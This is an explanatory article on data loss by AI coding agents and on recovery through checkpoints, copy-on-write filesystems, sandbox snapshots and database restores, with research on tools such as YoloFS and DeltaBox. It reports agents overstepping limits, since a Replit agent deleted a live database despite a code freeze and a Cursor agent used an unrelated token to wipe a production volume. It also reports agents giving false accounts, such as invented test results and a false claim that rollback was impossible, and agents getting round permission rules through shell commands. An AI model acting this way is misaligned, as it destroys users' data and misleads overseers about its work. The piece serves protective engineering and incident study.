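The command didn't contain `rm`, and a person asked to approve it would have had to notice the order in which Python executes the parts of a single line. _Z11 suggested that Antigravity take a checkpoint before batch edits and stop when many source files suddenly become empty or much shorter. Stopping then is a good idea because the trigger is the change to the files, whatever command caused it. Antigravity would still need the checkpoint to restore the files already emptied.

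This is one person's account, and the user withheld the project's name and code. Someone replying on Google's behalf couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version and any logs. The undo may have failed because Antigravity didn't track the Python command's changes, but a bug in the undo button would look the same to the user. A Cursor user had a similar experience in 2025. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, the user reported a change that didn't appear among the chat's edits and that only Git, not the restore button, could reverse.

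### A study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. These give a broader view of such losses than individual forum posts, which can't show whether there is a pattern. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

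They sorted the reports by how much each one established:

- 158 incidents, with confirmed harm;
- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent;
- 83 weaknesses, flaws without a demonstrated impact.

The researchers first analyzed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions for labeling impact and causes. An AI agent then labeled all 290 reports, so the researchers could check their labels for the first 100 and had draft labels for the other 190. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

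The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown. The agent overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases there was harm outside the project, split fairly evenly between system files, the user's other files, and secrets such as access keys. A checkpoint of the project folder would not have helped with any of it.

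Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the data, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% | Restoring a file with a Git command |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | Restoring from backups |
| Unrecoverable | 40% | Personal files without a backup; work not yet committed to Git |

In the unrecoverable cases, the user lost either all the affected data (23%) or part of it (17%). Some of these cases are leaks, which no checkpoint can undo because an attacker who has obtained a password still has it after the files are restored.

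Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but the agents mostly didn't. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results. An agent can easily miss the harm because the model receives the same printed output as the harness. If `rm` deletes the wrong folder and prints nothing, the model can't tell that anything went wrong unless it looks at the files.

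The study also assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one. The model contributed to 168, usually by taking an action that didn't match the user's request. Harness failures contributed to 218. In 77 reports, the harness's rules for its built-in tools didn't apply to shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could still use `rm`. Another 52 labels were for filters that judged a command by its text and missed its effect, though some reports may have both labels. These numbers concern the rules for what an agent may do, and the study has no separate category for failed checkpoints.

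One possible response is to record changes in the filesystem, which receives every program's writes, including those from shell commands. The same paper's filesystem, YoloFS, does this.

The percentages depend on what people choose to report. Someone who loses a year of photographs is more likely to open a GitHub issue than a developer who reverses a bad edit in ten seconds, so the unrecoverable share is probably higher in these reports than among all mistakes. Losses that nobody noticed are also missing from the sample, except for the few that security researchers uncovered. Nor does the number of reports per product show which is safer. Claude Code has 97 and Copilot 28, but the difference could come from the number of users, how much they let the agent do or how readily they post bugs in public.

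Above all, public reports can't show how often agent sessions lose data, because that requires knowing both how many sessions took place and how many of them lost data. The study's 158 confirmed incidents could have come from a million sessions in those two years or from a billion. Vendors could estimate the rate better by sampling sessions from their own usage data, but they would also have to check the files on disk, because a transcript of shell commands has the same gaps as the data available to the harness.

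## Copy-on-write filesystems and sandbox snapshots

Programs create, change, rename and delete files by sending requests to the operating system, which passes them to the filesystem, the software that organizes files on the disk. The filesystem receives the same delete requests whether the agent deletes a folder with `rm` or a build script deletes it, so a checkpoint at this level doesn't depend on predicting what a command will do.

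Agents use the shell often enough for this to matter. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that 60.4% of tool calls were shell commands in recorded sessions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Only 5.3% of the 12,483 commands contained a redirect, one of the few visible signs that a command writes to a file.

### Copying only what changes

The simplest way to protect files is to copy all of them before each risky command. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents a prototype that does this. It blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, lets read-only commands run freely, and copies the project folder before running any other command. It then restores the copy if the command fails and discards it if the command succeeds.

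Installing a Python package in a 250 MB project took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times work out to about 39%. The prototype restored the folder in all 20 trials in which a command failed. However, it detects failure by the exit code, so if a build script deletes the source folder and exits normally, the prototype treats the command as successful and discards its copy of the deleted files.

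Copy-on-write avoids most of the copying. A filesystem stores a file as a series of blocks, often 4 KB each, and keeps a list of where they are. Suppose a 1 MB file has 256 blocks. To take a snapshot, a copy-on-write filesystem keeps the current list and copies no blocks. If a program then overwrites a few characters in block 100, the filesystem writes the new version of the block to an unused part of the disk. The file's current list now points to the new version, the snapshot's list still points to the old one, and both lists point to the same 255 unchanged blocks.

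| | Blocks stored with full copies | Blocks stored with copy-on-write |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 256 | 256 |
| After one snapshot and a change to one block | 512 | 257 |
| After ten snapshots, each followed by a change to one block | 2,816 | 266 |

The lists also take up some space, though far less than the blocks. Deleting a file requires no copying, because the filesystem keeps its blocks for as long as any snapshot refers to them. Deleting a 10 GB dataset therefore doesn't free 10 GB until every snapshot that includes it is deleted.

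The saving is smaller when a program rewrites a whole file. Changing one word in the 1 MB file with `sed -i` produces 256 new blocks. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) replayed real agent edits and measured how much data reached the disk. For files of 128 to 256 KiB, each edit wrote 174 KiB on a filesystem that shares blocks and 320.5 KiB on one that doesn't.

### OverlayFS layers and ZFS or Btrfs snapshots

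OverlayFS, which comes with Linux, adds copy-on-write to an existing disk by merging two folders into one view. The lower folder holds the original files, and OverlayFS never writes to it. The upper folder starts empty and receives every change. When a program first writes to an original file, OverlayFS copies the whole file into the upper folder and changes the copy. When a program deletes an original file, OverlayFS hides it with a marker in the upper folder. Discarding the upper folder undoes all of these changes.

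ZFS and Btrfs are complete filesystems that copy only the changed blocks of a file instead of the whole file. Their snapshots are fast; Wu and colleagues measured 12 to 22 milliseconds per ZFS snapshot in tests that included changing 100 MB of data and creating 1,000 small files.

| | OverlayFS | ZFS and Btrfs |
|---|---|---|
| Works with files already on an ordinary Linux disk | Yes | No, the user has to move them to a disk in the new format |
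| First small change to a large file | Copies the whole file | Writes the changed blocks |
| Renaming a large original file | Copies the whole file | Changes only the directory entry |
| Whose changes it records | Those of programs using the merged view | Those of every program writing to that part of the disk |
| A snapshot after every command | Needs another layer each time | Needs no extra layers |

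Zhong and colleagues object to using either OverlayFS or filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs for coding agents. A single OverlayFS upper folder holds the combined result of all commands, so the user can discard everything but can't undo only the last command. Adding a layer per command solves this, but then the filesystem may have to search every layer to find a file. In their test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers exceeded a limit in Linux. ZFS and Btrfs don't have this problem, but rolling one of them back can also remove edits the user made since the snapshot.

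BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents that try several solutions at once, gives each attempt its own layer. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an agent can try three fixes in three branches and commit the first that passes the tests. BranchFS then copies that branch's changes into the parent folder and invalidates the other two. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

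BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel, so it needs no administrator rights, but file operations are slower. Wang and Zheng consider it fast enough because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Zhong and colleagues found that BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build of the Linux kernel, and a bug stopped their test after that build. For projects with heavy builds, that delay is longer than the wait for a model's response.

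### One command in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built the filesystem YoloFS after studying public reports of lost files. It sits on top of the user's existing filesystem and covers the whole disk, not just the project folder. Every command the agent runs goes through YoloFS, while the user's other programs still use the original files.

Suppose the agent fixes a line in `src/app.py` and then runs `make package`, whose scripts secretly delete the source folder, the README and the license. When the agent opened `src/app.py` to edit it, YoloFS copied the file into a separate store and recorded in memory that this path now leads the agent to the copy. The original file still has the old line. With this approach, called staging, the agent works with its changes as if they were real, but they haven't reached the user's files.

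As the scripts run, YoloFS marks each deleted path as absent from the agent's view and leaves the original in place. It puts the new package in the store and records each change in a journal, along with what the path pointed to before. Renaming changes only the record of where a path points, so YoloFS can rename a large file without copying it.

When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. It then gives the agent a list of differences from the previous snapshot, including the deletion of `src/`, `README.md` and `LICENSE`.

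The agent can then return to the snapshot from before the command, an operation called travel in YoloFS. YoloFS replays the journal up to that point to rebuild the earlier view, and the deleted files reappear with the fix to `src/app.py` intact. If the agent had changed `src/app.py` after the snapshot, YoloFS would have put that change in a new copy, so the earlier version would still exist. Travel keeps the abandoned part of the journal, so the user can inspect it later and the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the snapshot it restores.

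At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes. Committing writes them to the original files. Aborting clears the store and the journal and leaves the originals unchanged. The user can also leave the changes staged and decide later. YoloFS doesn't let the agent commit or abort.

### How well agents and users can use the information

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code the same 11 projects with hidden destructive effects, this time with YoloFS. After each command, the agent received a list of changed files but no extra instruction to look for damage. In eight projects, it recognized that something was wrong and returned to the previous snapshot without help. In one, a code checker deleted two files, and Claude reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool. The checker was a compiled program without source code, so the agent couldn't have found the problem by reading a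 script first.

In the other three projects, Claude accepted the damage. In one, a deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. In the others, an installer replaced the project's configuration and `.env` file with default values, and a repair tool reset two settings files. Claude also considered these changes reasonable. The originals were still intact in all 11 projects, so the user could have rejected the changes before committing.

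The study didn't test whether users would reject them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a replaced `.env` file is much easier to notice in a list of three changes than among the thousands of files a package installation can create. A user who commits without reading the list applies the harmful changes anyway.

Staging also lets the agent work with fewer interruptions, because the user no longer has to approve changes inside the project in advance. But staging can't undo reading a password, so YoloFS has to block that access before it happens. The user can set a path to allow all access, ask before any access, ask before writing, permit only reading, or block everything. By default, YoloFS asks before the agent accesses the home directory. The user's answer applies to the path, so the agent can't get around it by using another command.

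Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on interruptions with 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder. Some tasks stayed inside the project and others went outside it.

| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

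Claude Code with YoloFS did not ask for permission to work inside the project. Codex did as well overall because its sandbox also allows such work and it asks only when a command has to run outside the sandbox. But Codex gives users less protection because it doesn't stage changes to project files.

These figures count only the questions that block the agent, so they exclude the time a user spends on the final review. Because a test program answered every question by allowing access, the results show how often YoloFS interrupts, but not whether people make better decisions when it does.

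YoloFS slows work only slightly. In a test that built the Linux kernel, applied patches and rebuilt it, YoloFS was about as fast as ordinary storage until the final commit, which took an extra 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. The test ran on a 16-core server with a solid-state disk.

### Restored files and a running program

A filesystem snapshot doesn't contain the memory of running programs. Suppose the development server in the sample session started after the agent had edited `app.py`, and loaded the edited version. If the developer restores the old file, the server can keep running the edited version from memory. The developer might test the shop, find the fault still there and conclude that the restore had failed.

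A program may also hold an open file that the restore replaces, or its memory may record that it created a folder that no longer exists. Dong and colleagues point out that the opposite mismatch is just as bad. If a rollback restores only the memory, the program resumes with files that have changed since the memory was saved. The files and memory have to come from the same point in time.

Many agent sessions avoid the problem because each command starts a program, waits for it to finish and leaves nothing running. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when a system can safely discard a sandbox and rebuild it from its files:

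- The conversation and the agent's progress are stored outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process and doesn't depend on a server, open connection or interactive program from an earlier one.
- Everything that later actions need is in designated folders.
- The current action and every process it started have finished.

If a session breaks any of these rules, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running.

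Wu and colleagues measured how often saved files are enough by replaying 100 tasks per setup that an agent had already solved and crashing the sandbox once at a random point in each. On SWE-bench, where an agent fixes bugs in software projects, recovering the conversation and files was enough every time. On Terminal-Bench, it was enough in only 28% of tasks with Claude Code and 42% with another agent, iFlow, because many tasks depended on programs that were still running. The results show that whether saved files are enough depends heavily on the kind of work, but the percentages don't apply directly to an ordinary file rollback, which leaves programs running with outdated memory instead of ending them as a crash does.

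The shell's state is also worth saving, including the current folder, temporary settings and background jobs. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes Waypoint, a tool that saves the terminal session along with files and processes. In DAPLab's tests, a system that saved files and process memory but lost the terminal session did worse than one that saved only files, because its checkpoints were slower and the missing session confused the agent.

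### Saving processes and whole machines

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves running processes on Linux. It freezes a process and its children, writes their memory and a record of their open files to disk, and can later restore the processes. It doesn't copy the files themselves, so agent systems combine it with a filesystem snapshot, as Guo and colleagues do with ZFS.

A CRIU checkpoint takes longer when more memory is in use. On a 128-core Amazon server with fast local disks, Wu and colleagues found that saving 16 processes of 128 MB each at the same time took 1.3 seconds, while saving 64 processes of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. A developer with one agent would rarely notice the 1.3-second delay, but a company running a hundred sandboxes on a machine can't take a full checkpoint of each after every command.

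A virtual machine snapshot saves more than a filesystem snapshot because it includes memory. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the software that runs it can pause the whole computer and save its memory. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, saves the memory and the state of the simulated hardware, according to its documentation. The disk needs a separate snapshot from the same moment. Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs service saves both memory and disk, including background programs and open files, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*.

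E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, also uses Firecracker. When a user pauses a sandbox, E2B saves its files and memory by default, including running processes. E2B says it can also take a snapshot of a running sandbox and start many new ones from it. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes an option that saves only the disk and reboots the sandbox when the user resumes it.

Even a full snapshot may not preserve network connections, because it saves only the sandbox's end of each one while the computer at the other end keeps running. E2B drops connections to outside clients whenever a sandbox pauses, and programs have to reconnect afterwards. Starting several machines from one snapshot also creates a security problem, which Firecracker's *Snapshot support* lists among its known issues. The machines start with the same random number generator state, so two of them could generate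 the same secret key.

### Making full checkpoints cheaper

DeltaBox speeds up checkpoints by saving only what has changed since the last one. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in their code-repair sessions changed about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of file data. For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can switch layers while programs have files open. A checkpoint freezes the current layer and adds an empty one for later changes.

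For memory, DeltaBox uses fork, an operating system feature that duplicates a process. The two copies share their memory until one changes a piece of it, so this too is copy-on-write. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the copy. To roll back, it stops the current process, switches to the matching file layers and forks a new process from the frozen copy. It also saves each checkpoint with CRIU in the background, in case it later has to remove the frozen copy to free memory.

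Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other methods on sessions in which an agent tried different fixes for SWE-bench bugs and often returned to an earlier attempt. Each session had about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The tests ran on a 96-core server with a fast solid-state disk, and DeltaBox's virtual machine had 8 GB of memory.

| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
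| Copy the project; on restore, restart the agent and repeat its commands | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
| Firecracker memory snapshot with a disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2.6 s |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, Tencent's virtual machine sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox takes checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so they added no delay in this test. If the agent has left other processes running, such as the development server in the sample session, DeltaBox has to restore from the CRIU copy. This slower method took 9.3 milliseconds.

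Firecracker's target for resuming a machine with 512 MB of memory on an Intel processor is under 8 milliseconds, much less than the times in the table. But that target covers only resuming the machine. Dong and colleagues also counted the wait until the agent inside responded, which took up 61% of E2B's restore time.

DeltaBox is also faster partly because it restores only the agent's processes and the folder with the task's code, not the virtual machine's other files or operating system. If an agent changes a settings file outside the code folder, that change can remain after a rollback, whereas restoring a snapshot of the whole machine would reverse it.

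Crab, a system by Wu and colleagues, saves time by skipping checkpoints that would contain nothing new. After each turn, a monitor in the Linux kernel checks whether any file or running process has changed, ignoring processes that have already ended. Crab then saves the files, the processes, both or neither. With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, it skipped the checkpoint on 87% of turns. The monitor missed no changes in 2,063 turns that the researchers had labeled by hand.

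Like DeltaBox, Crab takes checkpoints while the agent waits for the model. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete. In the crash tests, Crab recovered every task correctly, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than they would have without crashes or checkpoints. Taking a full checkpoint after every turn also recovered every task correctly, but with 96 sandboxes on one server, it made Claude Code's tasks take 3.8 times as long.

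When a sandbox contains the agent, restoring it after a crash can make the agent repeat steps it has already completed. Suppose the agent writes "a" to a file and then appends "b", and a crash returns its memory to the point before the append. If Crab only restored the newer file, the agent would append "b" again and the file would read "abb". Crab avoids this by giving the restarted agent the recorded results of completed steps until it catches up.

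Agents could also use such a system to clean up after themselves. Wu and colleagues examined a session in which Claude had to start a virtual machine and spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing earlier attempts. One process would not stop and blocked a network port for about three minutes. The researchers estimated from the recorded timeline that replacing the cleanup with one-second rollbacks would have cut the session from 434 to 307 seconds, though an agent would still have to choose the right moment to go back to.

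### The edge of the sandbox

A sandbox can restore only what is inside it, but a program with network access can also change things elsewhere. Yan acknowledges that a filesystem snapshot can't undo an HTTP request already sent, and proposes following the request with a compensating action. Wang and Zheng would instead hold outgoing requests until the user commits, but BranchFS doesn't do this yet. Dong and colleagues say that undoing changes to a remote database requires the cooperation of the service that runs it.

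Shared credentials weaken a sandbox's isolation. A production database password still works inside a virtual machine, so putting it there gives the agent access to the real data. Cutting off the network prevents this, but the agent may need the network to install packages, and an agent that runs inside the sandbox needs it to reach the model. A test account or a read-only account limits the damage without disconnecting the sandbox.

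Secrets can leave the machine even if the agent never tries to send them anywhere. When an agent prints a file that contains an access key, the key goes to the model with the rest of the conversation, and the model usually runs on another company's servers. Deleting the file or restoring an old snapshot doesn't remove the key from those servers, so the user has to revoke it and create a new one.

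Staging protects the user's files only until the commit, which replaces the originals. If the user approves a long list of changes and notices the next day that a file is missing, YoloFS's staged version won't help, because the commit has already deleted the original. The user then needs a Git commit or a backup from before the session.

### The sample session with staging or a full snapshot

For this comparison, the developer either ran the whole session in YoloFS and now aborts it, or ran the session in a virtual machine and now restores a full snapshot taken before it. In the second case, the virtual machine contains both the project and the settings file.

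| Effect | YoloFS, after an abort | Full virtual machine snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `app.py` | Original unchanged | Restored |
| 2. File changed by `sed -i` | Original unchanged | Restored |
| 3. Ignored data file deleted by `rm` | Original unchanged | Restored |
| 4. Settings file in the home directory | Original unchanged | Restored |
| 5. Development server | The developer has to stop it | Gone, as it was before the session |
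| 6. Rows in the hosted database | Not restored | Not restored |
| 7. Email | Not recalled | Not recalled |
| 8. Card charge | Not refunded | Not refunded |

Both methods protect the ignored data file, which Claude Code's checkpoints miss and a shadow repository would probably leave out. They also protect the settings file whether the agent changes it with an edit tool or a shell command. Restoring a full snapshot taken twenty minutes after the server starts also brings back the server with the test orders in its memory.

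If the developer had given the agent a test database inside the virtual machine, the same snapshot would have restored the deleted rows too.

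## Databases: what a rollback restores and what it leaves

When an app uses a hosted database, the project folder contains the code that queries the database and often its address and password, but none of the data. If an agent deletes three customer accounts with a database command, no project file changes, so a file checkpoint has nothing to restore. Restoring an earlier version of a script doesn't undo what the newer version did to the data either, because a restore only rewrites files and doesn't run any code.

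An agent often changes the code and the database together, and restoring only the code can leave them mismatched. Suppose the agent fixing the billing fault renames the column `rate` to `tax_rate` and updates `app.py` to match. After a restore, the old `app.py` queries `rate`, a column that no longer exists, so those queries fail. If the agent instead added a required currency column, the old code can still read orders but can't save new ones, because it supplies no currency.

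The worst mismatch produces no error. If the agent converted every price in the database from dollars to cents before the rollback, a $50 item is still stored as 5000. The restored code reads that as $5,000 and may charge a customer that amount.

*Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025), from the database company Neon, warns that rolling back only the code can lead to broken queries, mismatched data and failed migrations. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure. An agent that resumes work from the old code may write a migration to add a column that the database already has, and the migration will fail.

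Platforms that host both the code and the database can avoid these mismatches by saving them at the same moment. Replit does this for one of an app's two databases.

### What a Replit checkpoint contains

Replit Agent writes and runs an app from a user's description and helps publish it on the web. The agent works with a development database that holds test data, while the published app uses a separate production database that holds real customers' data.

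Replit Agent creates checkpoints at milestones, such as when it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a serious error. According to Replit, each checkpoint also creates a Git commit. After a rollback, the user can go forward to a later checkpoint, but new changes turn the later checkpoints into an alternate branch of the history.

Replit's documentation has changed on whether a rollback includes the development database. In July 2025, according to the quick-start guide quoted by The Stack, every rollback included database changes. Later, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback left the database alone by default, and users had to select "Database" under the additional rollback options to include it. The current documentation doesn't offer that choice. Replit says a rollback now restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, and a confirmation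 dialog lists all three. That dialog is worth reading for anyone who remembers the optional version, because a rollback also removes test data entered since the checkpoint.

| Part of the app | After a checkpoint rollback |
|---|---|
| Project files, packages and settings | Restored |
| Conversation and the agent's memory | Restored |
| Development database | Restored |
| Production database | Unchanged |
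| Published app | Keeps running the published code until the user publishes again |

Replit Agent can't modify the production database directly, but since February 2026 it has been able to read production data through a read-only copy (Replit, 2026). The agent's mistakes can still reach production when the user publishes. Publishing applies structural changes from the development database, so a column the agent dropped during testing can disappear from production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. Faults in the app's own code are harder to catch. If the agent writes a cleanup routine that deletes the wrong accounts, the published app will run it on real accounts, and rolling back to a checkpoint won't restore them.

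To recover production data, the user needs a point-in-time restore, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. Replit turns this on when it creates a production database and keeps seven days of history by default. Users can shorten that period or turn the feature off, and those on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend the period to 28 days.

In September 2026 Replit (2026) added scheduled backups, which save a full copy of the production database once a day. The user has to turn them on and can keep each copy for seven days, or up to 28 on the more expensive plans. They cost less than a long history, but Replit makes the copy around midnight, so restoring one in the evening discards nearly a day of orders.

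A point-in-time restore doesn't change the code. To return both the code and the production data to Tuesday morning, the user restores the production database, rolls back to the matching checkpoint and publishes the app again. The rollback also returns the development database to Tuesday.

These protections apply to databases that Replit manages. An app can also use a database from another company, such as Supabase, with a password the user has stored in the project's settings. A Replit rollback doesn't cover that database, and the password's permissions determine what the agent can do there.

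### Disk snapshots and database branches

Until December 4, 2025, Replit used Neon for its development databases. New ones now run on Replit's own servers alongside the app, and Replit is moving the older ones there. Production databases are still on Neon.

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes Replit's system for making instant copies of a project's filesystem and keeping versions of its database. The instant copies depend on copy-on-write. This method suits databases because PostgreSQL, the database program Replit uses, stores its tables in ordinary files on a disk and writes every change to a log before updating them. If a disk snapshot captures an unfinished update, PostgreSQL can repair the tables from the log when it next starts, as it would after a power cut.

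Neon builds the version history into the database's storage instead. It records each change as a difference from the previous state, so it can reconstruct the database at any moment within its retention period. A Neon branch is a separate version of the database that starts from one of those moments. Branches use copy-on-write too, so creating one copies no data.

Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes how Replit used branches when its development databases were on Neon. If a user asked to preview a checkpoint from three days earlier, the two systems took these steps:

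1. Replit asked Neon for a branch at the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. Neon started a temporary database server for the branch, and Replit connected the preview to it.
3. Replit loaded the Git commit and the agent's memory from the same checkpoint, then built and started the old version of the app.

The user could click through the old app and place test orders without affecting the current database, because the preview wrote only to its branch. If the user then chose to roll back, Replit promoted the branch, replacing the current database with it.

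Before App History, starting a new chat with the agent cut the user off from the checkpoints in the old one. A reply in the Replit forum thread *Double-edged sword* explained that each rollback paired a commit with a database version, and that restoring only the code could leave the two out of sync. App History put the checkpoints from all chats into one timeline, but the database history behind it typically went back no more than seven days.

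Neon also offers companies a way to build checkpoints like these into their own agents. In the demonstration that Landgraf and Soto describe, the platform takes a snapshot of the app's database after each prompt and records the snapshot's identifier in a second database. To go back, it looks up the identifier, uses Neon to restore that snapshot and waits for the restore to finish. The second database is necessary because a restore would otherwise also revert the list of checkpoints and remove the later ones from it.

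The demonstration takes snapshots of the production branch. This is fine for an app that only its developer uses, but in a live shop, customers also write to that database.

### Forty orders and three deleted accounts

Suppose the sample session's web shop runs on a platform built like Neon's demonstration, so its checkpoints include the live database. The platform takes a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:20 the agent deletes three rows, which turn out to be customer accounts. When the developer notices at 11:00, 40 orders have come in since the checkpoint, 15 before the deletion and 25 after.

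The developer could recover the accounts in three ways.

| Recovery at 11:00 | Deleted accounts | 15 orders before the deletion | 25 orders after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 10:00 checkpoint | Return | Lost | Lost |
| Restore the live database to just before 10:20 | Return | Kept | Lost |
| Copy the accounts from a separate version of the database | Return | Kept | Kept |

Restoring the checkpoint undoes the deletion and everything else that happened to the database after 10:00. Those 40 customers may have paid and received confirmation emails, but the shop's database no longer has their orders. The shop may also give their order numbers to other people, because PostgreSQL usually assigns such numbers from a counter stored in the database, and the restore returns that counter to its 10:00 value.

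A point-in-time restore saves the 15 earlier orders if the developer knows when the deletion happened. The agent's transcript may give the time. On Replit, it's better to guess slightly too late than too early, because after one restore the developer can restore to an earlier time but not a later one. Restoring to 10:21 leaves the accounts missing, but a second restore can go back a little further, whereas restoring to 10:05 permanently loses the orders from the next 15 minutes.

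Under the same rule, the developer should stop the shop from taking new orders and export the recent ones before restoring anything. Afterwards, the developer can add the exported orders to the restored database. By contrast, restoring one of Replit's scheduled backups doesn't delete the current data, but only Replit's support staff can bring that data back.

Copying only the deleted accounts back avoids most of this, because the live database keeps running. The developer first creates a copy of the database as it stood just before 10:20. Neon can do this with a branch, and it also lets users look through past data before they restore it (Neon, 2025). Railway, another hosting company, says its point-in-time restores always create a separate database next to the live one. The developer then finds the three accounts in the copy and inserts them into the live database.

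Restoring the three deleted customer accounts takes more care than clicking a restore button. Deleting an account may also have deleted the addresses and saved baskets linked to it, and the developer has to find and copy those too. One of the customers may have noticed the missing account at 10:40, registered again with the same email address and placed an order. If the shop allows only one account per email address, the database will reject the old account. Someone then has to decide which account to keep and move the new order to it if necessary.

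According to Neon, databases that have changed independently can't be safely merged the way Git merges two versions of a source file. In this example, a merge program could list every account that exists in the old version but not in the live one. But that list would also include an account that a customer closed at 10:45, and the tables alone don't show which deletions were mistakes.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

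Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit Agent. Both the app and its database were on Replit, according to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. On July 18, 2025, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

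Lemkin had declared a code freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his approval. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. When asked what had happened, the agent said it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when queries returned no results. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it's weak evidence of why the agent acted. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the damage with made-up reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

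The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback didn't support databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Replit, however, said it had restored the data from a backup, and it called the agent's claim a hallucination.

Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Yet news coverage still repeated the false claim after Lemkin corrected it. An Analytics India Magazine article that also covered Replit's later fixes reported that nobody could reverse the deletion, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the loss as having happened without a rollback.

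A wrong answer of this kind can make a recoverable loss permanent. Replit's database history typically went back seven days at the time, so a user who believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the data by hand would have missed the chance to restore it. An agent's answers about a platform's backups can draw only on its training, the documents in its context and whatever it can look up, any of which may be out of date. Before accepting that data is gone, it makes sense to check the restore menu and the documentation, and then ask the provider.

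*AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad announced a one-click restore from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change code. He also said that the agent would have to consult Replit's internal documentation, a requirement that addresses the false claim about rollback.

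Separating the databases was the most important change, because protecting live data no longer depends on the model following an instruction. Before the change, Lemkin's agent was working on the live data, so the rollback that reversed its code could also reverse the deletion. Now a rollback on Replit never changes the production database. A developer can therefore undo a bad feature without erasing 40 orders, but can recover live data only from the point-in-time history and the backups.

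### The PocketOS deletion and its missing backups

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them along with the data. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Two accounts agree on the main events: *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), from Railway, which hosted the database.

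On Friday, April 24, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a service stores its data. The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used the shell program `curl` to send Railway a single request, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which was the production volume. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

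PocketOS's recent backups disappeared too, and the latest copy Crane could still use was three months old. Railway's *Backups* feature offered daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. These copies help when a program writes bad data to a volume, but Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that wiping the volume deletes all of its backups.

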